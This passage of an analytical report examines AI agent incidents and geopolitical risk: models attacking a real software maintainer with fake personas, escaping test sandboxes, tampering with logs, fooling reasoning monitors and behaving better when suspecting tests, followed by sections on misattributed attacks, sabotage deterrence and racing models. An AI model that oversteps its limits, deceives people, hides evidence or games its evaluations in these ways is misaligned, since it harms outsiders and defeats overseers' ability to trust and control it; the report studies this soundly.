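The bias can also weaken oversight. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's working notes for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's public models, would have blocked it.

Anthropic offers the reassurance that every model stayed within the task, worked alone and did not try to hide evidence. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. That number makes the incidents look rarer than they are, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to reach a real target.

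### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw the behaviour far more often in its own test. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the agents did not have to break out of the test environment to reach real targets.

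In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unconnected with the exercise. It then created several fake people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

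Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look unsolvable, which resembles what happened at OpenAI. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's statement that its models worked alone and hid nothing is therefore true of its own four incidents but not of this one.

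AISI then replayed the attack in a simulation, where no action could reach a real person. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to its summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was off limits. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared its next move.

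The model's excuses were poor. It treated a file written for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was fake, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the computer's clock, which showed the correct year, 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported going ahead. They suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let the task continue, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data and call their evidence indirect.

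The gap between answers and actions probably matters more than the bad logic. A developer who checked Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have thought it understood its limits. Five of the other six models in this part of the study showed a similar gap, though for three it mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

### Better results and the suspicion of being tested

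The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would do the same thing. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its working notes when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
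| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, and another test supports this. Anthropic measured biased reasoning with a new evaluation that it had kept out of training, and found the lowest rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

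The size of the improvement depends on the test, however. When Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the two newer models almost never attacked. Their actions in Anthropic's version may be more excusable, because they acted only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

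A more serious problem is that the newer models often suspect that someone is testing their conduct. In the simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its working notes in only 2% of runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues found much more suspicion in Anthropic's later models, which rarely or never attacked. If a model behaves better when it suspects such a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

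A hypothetical model suspects it is being tested in 96 of 100 runs. It behaves well in all of those but misbehaves in three of the other four, so its measured failure rate is 3%. A second model that misbehaves 3% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test, would get the same score. In ordinary work, where a model has little reason to suspect a test, the first would misbehave about 75% of the time and the second still 3%. Comparing runs with and without suspicion would help tell the two models apart, but 300 runs of the first would include only about 12 without suspicion, and those 12 might be unusual in other ways.

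By contrast, a model that attacks a target it suspects is fake may be less dangerous than its score suggests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its score of 32% may be too high as a guide to its behaviour on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 wrongly called real people simulated.

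XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI differ over why the newer Claude models behave better. Anthropic has some evidence that better training helped, since adding more alignment exercises to a model's training improved its results on the evaluation of biased reasoning. AISI does not deny that training may have helped, but says it cannot separate that effect from the models' greater awareness of being tested. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has published an estimate of how large each is.

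### A small instance of the feared failure, or a fault that developers repaired

Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one at this level. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this view, the incidents are a small-scale example of what Bostrom and Carlsmith described, in which a capable planner acquires access, credentials and allies because they help with its task. OpenAI found, for example, that some agents using the message board stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group.

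The less alarming view is that these systems pursued their tasks too aggressively because their training had rewarded it, in conditions that removed nearly every safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed off. Developers had given models hacking tasks, some with no legitimate way to succeed, and had not monitored them closely. People then found the fault and changed both the training and the sandboxes. This fits the account of AI as a normal technology, in which control comes from many ordinary precautions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) adds that Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

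The two views have more in common than their supporters tend to admit. The argument about control requires only a system that will do harmful things to finish its task, so the fact that the agents were merely trying to pass a test does not refute it. But sceptics can fairly reply that passing a test is a small, short-lived aim. An agent with such an aim gains little from lasting power, and a company can change the rewards before it gives a system a more ambitious task.

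If the alarming view is right, more capable models should find more ways to overstep their limits and get better at hiding it. OpenAI's models in the table fit this pattern, with attempts rising from 0% to 7% to 32% over three generations, though the last figure is doubtful. Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, which is also worrying because a more capable model with the same tendencies would overcome more of them. If the other view is right, serious failures should become rarer even as capability grows, and those that remain should mostly involve broken tasks and missing safeguards. Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 fit that prediction, apart from the doubt about their awareness of being tested.

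The most useful evidence would come from ordinary work, where tasks have solutions, safeguards are on and models seldom suspect a test. OpenAI has found that models write about being in a simulation in only 0.76% of its internal use. If monitoring of such work showed newer models deceiving people or breaking into systems at rates similar to those of older models, it would be hard to defend the claim that the problem has been fixed. An even clearer sign of danger would be a model that carried an aim from one task to the next, or acted to keep running after its task was over. A few years of steadily more capable models with no cases of deception or break-ins would be strong evidence against the alarming view.

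At present, a lack of public incident reports would prove little. Booth notes that California and New York require companies to disclose only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this incident. The Decoder reports that METR has nevertheless collected 44 cases of agents escaping from tests, fabricating results or working against their users' wishes.

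### From these agents to a superintelligence

Of the argument's premises, the incidents best support the one about unintended aims. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face, nor did anyone at Anthropic want Mythos 5 to invent people and pressure a stranger. But the models were mostly pursuing the goals they had been given, by means their developers would have forbidden. The agents that began collecting credentials for the group came closest to having a new aim, but they were doing so as part of a wider effort to cheat on a test.

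How much these incidents should change a sceptic's estimate depends on how likely the sceptic thought they were even if the premise was false. In the invented example used earlier to multiply the premises' probabilities, the sceptic gave a 30% chance that some very capable systems would pursue unintended aims. Suppose such incidents were 90% likely if that premise is true and 60% likely if it is false, because developers would make mistakes on the way to solving the problem. The odds then rise by half, which raises the sceptic's estimate from 30% to about 39%. If the sceptic had thought the incidents only 20% likely if the premise was false, the estimate should rise to about 66%.

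The evidence for the premise about avoiding correction is weaker. Agents adapted to OpenAI's repairs in early July, finding new routes within days. Agents also tampered with logs, and Mythos 5 hid evidence of its actions when someone challenged it. All of this protected progress on a task. None of the three organisations reports an agent that tried to prevent people from shutting it down, or that kept running after they had done so. The ExploitGym agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Agents with a strong drive to keep running would probably not have done this, although agents that cared only about the group's success might have.

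The incidents provide almost no evidence about the other two premises. The agents found flaws that professionals had missed, but they also got in one another's way and spent days attacking a company without improving their scores, so they fell short of a system far above human ability. Nothing they did came close to killing people on a large scale or taking power from a government. Fairly ordinary safeguards stopped them, such as a security alert or a maintainer who distrusted a stranger's code. AISI warns that in several of its cases the agent was only narrowly stopped, by a person's vigilance, and that no technical barrier there would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

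## How one danger could set off the other

Losing control of an AI system could cause a war, and so could the fear of losing control. An AI system might attack another country's networks without orders, and the victim might blame its rival. A government might sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project to stop it from producing a runaway system or a decisive military lead. A misaligned military AI system might work well for years and fail only in a crisis. Each of these scenarios involves several steps, and in each the evidence for one step is much thinner than for the rest.

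### An attack that nobody ordered

For a misattributed attack to start a war, an AI system has to break into foreign networks on its own and do serious damage. The country attacked has to blame its rival and retaliate before anyone finds the real cause. The rival, which knows it did not order the attack, then has to treat the retaliation as unprovoked.

AI agents have already broken into outsiders' networks without orders, and at least one victim could not tell whose agents they were. When Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the police, it did not know which model the attacker was using, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or one that anybody could download, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An early call to OpenAI would not have helped, because the company noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited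 in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits and tools. The security company Vectra AI notes in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that this attack left few such clues, because no known group was involved and the agents took their commands through public services that kept changing. Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack code. The company instead used a downloadable Chinese model and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A nuclear attack would be much easier to trace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that launch-detecting satellites and nuclear forensics leave an attacker little chance of staying hidden.

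A government may have ordered an attack even if an AI carried it out. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, AI did 80–90% of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. For an escaped agent, the answers might be a system on American servers, a private company, and nobody. A government in a hurry might consider only where the servers are and blame the United States.

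RAND put this problem to current and former American officials and policy analysts in four exercises in 2025, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They recognised that they could hardly do both. They did not learn that rogue agents were to blame until the second half of the exercise, set a week later. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive responses. The exercises were two-hour discussions among Americans, so although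 they show how hard the choice would be, they cannot be used to estimate how often a government would get it wrong.

Heavy retaliation before the facts are clear is the weakest step in this chain. In cyber wargames described in a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure who had attacked. Even so, some were willing to start retaliating against Russia while two security firms disagreed about who was responsible and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. A blackout during a crisis might also match what officials already expect. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a wargame about a Taiwan crisis in 2027, American intelligence detects Chinese preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need.

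### A blackout, hour by hour

Suppose the American and Chinese navies are in a standoff near Taiwan while an American company is testing AI agents on a task they cannot solve. Some of the agents get onto the internet and, in search of more computing power, break into the control system of a Chinese electricity grid.

| Time | What happens | What a call could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The agents' commands trip several substations, and 40 million people lose power | Nothing, because neither capital knows the cause |
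| Hour 1 | Chinese engineers trace the commands to rented servers in the United States. The blackout covers a naval base | Beijing can ask for an explanation. Washington can deny ordering an attack and offer to keep its ships where they are |
| Hour 3 | Washington questions its AI companies. The one responsible has seen no alarm and says it is not involved | Make things worse, if Washington passes on the company's answer as fact |
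| Hour 6 | A second region goes dark. Chinese commanders propose disabling American satellites | Beijing can send the addresses and code it has found, so that American companies can search their logs for them |
| Hour 10 | The company finds a match and shuts down its agents | Washington can explain what happened and hand over the records |

The call at hour 6 is probably the most useful, because the victim has the evidence that the company needs to recognise its own agents. The denial at hour 1 does little by itself to reassure Beijing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70% chance that Washington ordered the attack. A guilty government would deny it too, so the denial leaves the estimate at 70%. If an innocent government would hand over detailed records in 60% of such cases and a guilty one in only 10%, receiving the records would lower Beijing's estimate to 28%. Stopping the attack on request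 is less reassuring, because a government that had ordered it could also stop it.

Ten hours is optimistic. OpenAI took roughly ten days to confirm its role to Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and few governments would wait that long for an explanation during a blackout. If the agents had copied themselves beyond the company's reach, Washington could explain the attack but not end it, and the two countries could use the line only to coordinate their defences. A call would help least if the agents had disrupted a nuclear command network, because leaders might have only minutes to decide. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that past crisis management relied on decisions taking hours rather than seconds. Leaders would still have hours to respond to a blackout, unless either side had set its cyber weapons to retaliate automatically.

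### Striking a rival's AI project

A government might also start a war deliberately, to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such a war could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

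Some analysts start from the premise that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps even by finding all of a rival's nuclear submarines. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. These analysts also argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage, since they depend on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security. They expect states to disable any project that frightens them enough. Because every state knows this, they argue, none will make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, and it will arrive later and with more safeguards.

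Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. It begins with spying, then moves up to secret sabotage (such as corrupting a training run), open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects. The last idea follows the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

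The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious flaw, because sabotage costs a state much less than nuclear retaliation would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize for success is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of striking. With π at 5%, D at 100 and I at 1, the prize would have to exceed 1,920.

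The same formula fits a state deciding whether to race for superintelligence under MAIM. Now π is the chance of finishing despite sabotage, D is the damage from sabotage, and I is the cost of the project. If sabotage has an even chance of working, and D and I are both 1, racing is worthwhile for any prize above 3. Even if sabotage works 95% of the time, the threshold is only 39, which is low for a state that expects to dominate the world. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, so an effective threat would have to include attacks on much more than AI. That would raise D, but also the risk of a general war.

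Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM would be useful even if a determined rival kept going, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. This is reasonable, but weaker than the original claim that no state would dare to try. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other while both kept making progress.

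Critics also doubt that a state could know when to strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the point that would justify one. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can also deter, as American warnings about cyberattacks on the power grid seem to have done. But research is being automated gradually too. Companies already use AI for much of their research, and a foreign spy would have trouble telling 90% automation from 100%.

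A rival might also hide its project or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that burying a data centre can make construction take three to five times as long, and that hackers and insiders could still reach it. This answer is good for the largest projects today, but it becomes weaker if developers learn to train models across many smaller sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Secret sabotage also has limits. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged, and a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version.

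Sabotage could itself start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became hard to hack, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes. Mazarr and two colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce them. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, but a public doctrine of sabotage would also give each side a reason to suspect the other whenever a data centre caught fire or a training run failed. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the runs' unpredictability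 makes sabotage easier to hide.

Other RAND researchers recommend almost the opposite of MAIM's mutual vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI projects more resilient, and Mazarr would add promises not to attack the other side's projects. A data centre that could survive an attack would be a less tempting target, but under MAIM's logic a rival might see the fortifications as a sign that the other side is seeking dominance.

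The weakest step in this chain is the assumption that leaders would believe in the danger strongly and early enough to attack a nuclear power. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND paper on preventive attack finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. China would probably follow American projects closely, but a larger share of influential people there than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. In the early 1960s, the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it, even though China did not yet have a usable arsenal.

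### Misaligned systems inside armed forces

A misaligned military system could start a war without escaping its operators. It would have to pass its tests despite a fault that appears in a crisis and makes it push towards force. Its users would also have to miss the fault or feel unable to switch the system off. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so removing it could endanger the country. The pressure to keep the system running would be greatest in a crisis, when the fault appeared.

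Claude Mythos 5's actions differed from its statements, and its successors often suspected they were being tested. These findings are some evidence that tests can miss such faults. A military exercise may be easy for a system to recognise because the data are tidy and nobody dies, so the system could behave well in a thousand exercises but differently in its first real battle.

The least certain step is that the fault would lead to the use of force. A faulty system might just as easily freeze or hold its fire. However, researchers found that Mythos 5 tended to explain away any evidence against finishing its task. A system with the same tendency, if its task was to destroy missile launchers, might dismiss a report of a ceasefire as enemy deception. There is no public evidence that a military system has done this, though armed forces would probably keep such a failure secret.

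Copies of one model also fail together, which makes their errors look deliberate. Suppose each of 50 ship captains has an independent 1% chance of wrongly opening fire in a crisis. There is a 39% chance that at least one will, but almost no chance that many will. Now suppose all 50 ships follow the same model, and the crisis has a 1% chance of triggering a fault in it. A mistake is much less likely, but it could make all 50 ships fire at once. The other side could reasonably take a single shot for an accident, but would have reason to think that 50 ships firing together had been ordered to.

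### What an explanation could prevent

Misattribution has the best evidence of the three, because agents have attacked strangers and a victim has had to investigate without knowing whose agents they were. The argument about preventive attack rests almost entirely on reasoning about what leaders would believe, and the argument about military systems extends findings from commercial models to systems that outsiders cannot examine. These differences in evidence matter more for a demanding joint measure, such as opening data centres to foreign inspectors, than for a telephone line, which is easy to set up and would be useful in all three cases. A government could use the line to explain an escaped agent, ask whether a data centre fire was sabotage, or admit that a software fault had made its ships fire.

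The players in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had set up and used before any crisis. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would be useful in the blackout only if it included engineers and company staff as well as diplomats. The people receiving an explanation would also have to take it seriously, which could be harder if they relied on an AI adviser. In one of Payne's simulated crises, a model attributed an opponent's accident to the opponent's character.

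## How competition changes the odds

Several of the failures described so far had simple remedies. OpenAI could have run its monitoring software on the ExploitGym tests, and a navy can give its captains a second source to check before they fire. People who blame rivalry for both dangers argue that competitors skip such precautions to save time. Many people inside the AI companies agree. Mathematical models support this argument less consistently, with results that depend on how much the winner gains, how hostile the rivals are and who suffers when something goes wrong.

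### Security dilemmas and safety races

In a security dilemma, one state's defences make the other feel less safe, even if neither wants a war. If China buys drones to defend its coast, American planners may worry that the drones could also support an invasion of Taiwan, and respond by buying more of their own. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. AI fits the second condition unusually well, because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but can't tell from them what a drone's software allows it to do, which an update could change overnight.

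A safety race is a competition in which taking fewer precautions improves a competitor's chance of winning. Competitors can be in one even if none of them feels threatened, for example when two companies both want to be first with a new product.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing to artificial general intelligence is against a country's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. It rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both held back. Suppose two countries get 3 points each if both go slowly and 1 each if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each then has a reason to race even if it is sure that the other won't. But if racing alone is dangerous enough to reduce the 4 to a 2, a country that trusts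 its rival to go slowly does better by going slowly too. An agreement in the first game needs penalties, because each side would cheat even a rival it trusted. In the second game, each side only needs confidence that the other is complying.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

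A team gets 1 point if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is enmity. When enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both take full precautions, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0, so A wins, its system works, and B gets nothing. If B cut its safety to 0.79, it would score 0.21 and win, with a 79% chance that its system works. A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.98, B can respond with 0.77, and so on. The cuts end when A's safety reaches 0.2. A then scores 1.0, which B could match only by taking no precautions, and that would guarantee a disaster. A still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 80%.

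If enmity is 0.5, A can stop cutting precautions at a safety level of 0.4. To beat A, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, leaving it less than a 20% chance of getting 1 point. Letting A win gives B a 40% chance of half a point, which is at least as good. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With its lead of 0.2, A would take full precautions at an enmity of 0.2 or less.

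Dario Amodei made a similar point about leads in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He said a country two years ahead might spend six months of that time making its systems safe, whereas evenly matched rivals would have "no options". He therefore favours export controls, which preserve a lead by holding the rival back. Under the formula, a larger lead does increase the leader's safety, unless enmity rises in proportion. If a policy doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

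### Rivals, hostility and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
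| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as expected, but more information about capabilities can raise it too. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, because it will probably be beaten anyway. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a close second can see exactly how much safety it would have to cut to win, so the leader has to cut first.

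Neither pattern holds everywhere. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they also know each other's. Extra teams can also lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

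The result about information is a poor argument for general secrecy because it concerns knowledge of who is ahead, while inspectors or shared safety research would mostly reveal what precautions a rival takes. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### What the later models change

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states competing over a dangerous military technology in races that could be more or less decisive. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. They found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that revealing capabilities has opposite effects, because states that learn they are far apart compete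 less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to take risks.

The assumption about decisiveness probably explains most of the difference between the two models. If the slightest lead wins everything, learning that a rival is close is alarming. But if a small lead only raises the chance of victory from 50% to 52%, a close rival gains little by cutting safety, and openness can make the race safer. So it matters a great deal whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all the others or just have a better product for a year.

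Hostility also matters in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). A lagging state doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. A lagging state that is highly hostile and fairly capable may not wait.

Armstrong's model assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. Some sceptics doubt that anyone would race towards a disaster that would hit its maker first, but the model already includes that deterrent. The teams still cut corners because, when enmity is high, they consider losing as bad as the disaster. The deterrent is stronger in *To regulate or not* (2019), where the risk falls on the developers that skip precautions. Real incidents fall between these two cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,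 but they also took over part of OpenAI's own research systems, and the company stopped training while it dealt with the problem.

Self-interest is therefore a safeguard, especially against failures that a developer expects. It is weaker when the harm would far exceed the company's value, because its owners can't lose more than they invested. It also depends on developers judging the risk correctly. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead.

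The size of the disaster may not deter countries from racing either. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, if the winner gains a large enough advantage, players race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. For example, suppose a rival is certain to race and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If joining the race leaves that chance at 20%, the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, and even a small gain is a reason to join. But if joining makes both sides hurry and raises the chance to 25%, the size of the catastrophe matters. With an expected gain of 5 points from joining, a country should stay out if it would lose more than 100 points in a catastrophe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

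None of these models can give a probability for the real world, because nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What AI companies said, and what they did

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that warned of AI research becoming automated, is an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September. The letter describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but doesn't yet ask anyone to do so.

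The signatories know this pressure firsthand, so the letter is good evidence that it exists. But they include people who help set the pace, among them Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. An executive who doesn't want to slow down has a motive to blame the competition.

In early September Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He wants outside bodies to enforce safety standards on every company (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 12 September Amodei called for companies to improve AI models more slowly and warned that a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever other companies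 did (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access (post reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026).

Critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's case would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic's public policy chief did call for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, and a large company could probably afford to comply more easily than a small one. This is a reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but it doesn't make the warning false.

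The companies' actions were more modest than their words. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their agents attacked outsiders in July, then largely restarted once they strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Neither adopted a formal pause. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but it had released Astra by the time The Next Web reported on Pachocki's appeal.

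OpenAI also kept automating its research. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work, and that the company still hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the essay containing his warning, Pachocki said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But according to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Team A made a similar concession in the worked example.

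So companies will pause to repair a particular fault even if rivals keep going, which is better than we would expect in a pure safety race. But general worry about what the next model might do has not led them to pause. Altman's quick promise on evaluators also suggests that competitors can copy each other's precautions, at least when these are cheap and don't delay a product.

It is harder to show that competition caused the July incidents. OpenAI kept testing after its first alarms, but in its published account it blamed weak monitoring and badly designed tasks. A company without competitors might have made the same mistakes.

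### Whether the United States could pause alone

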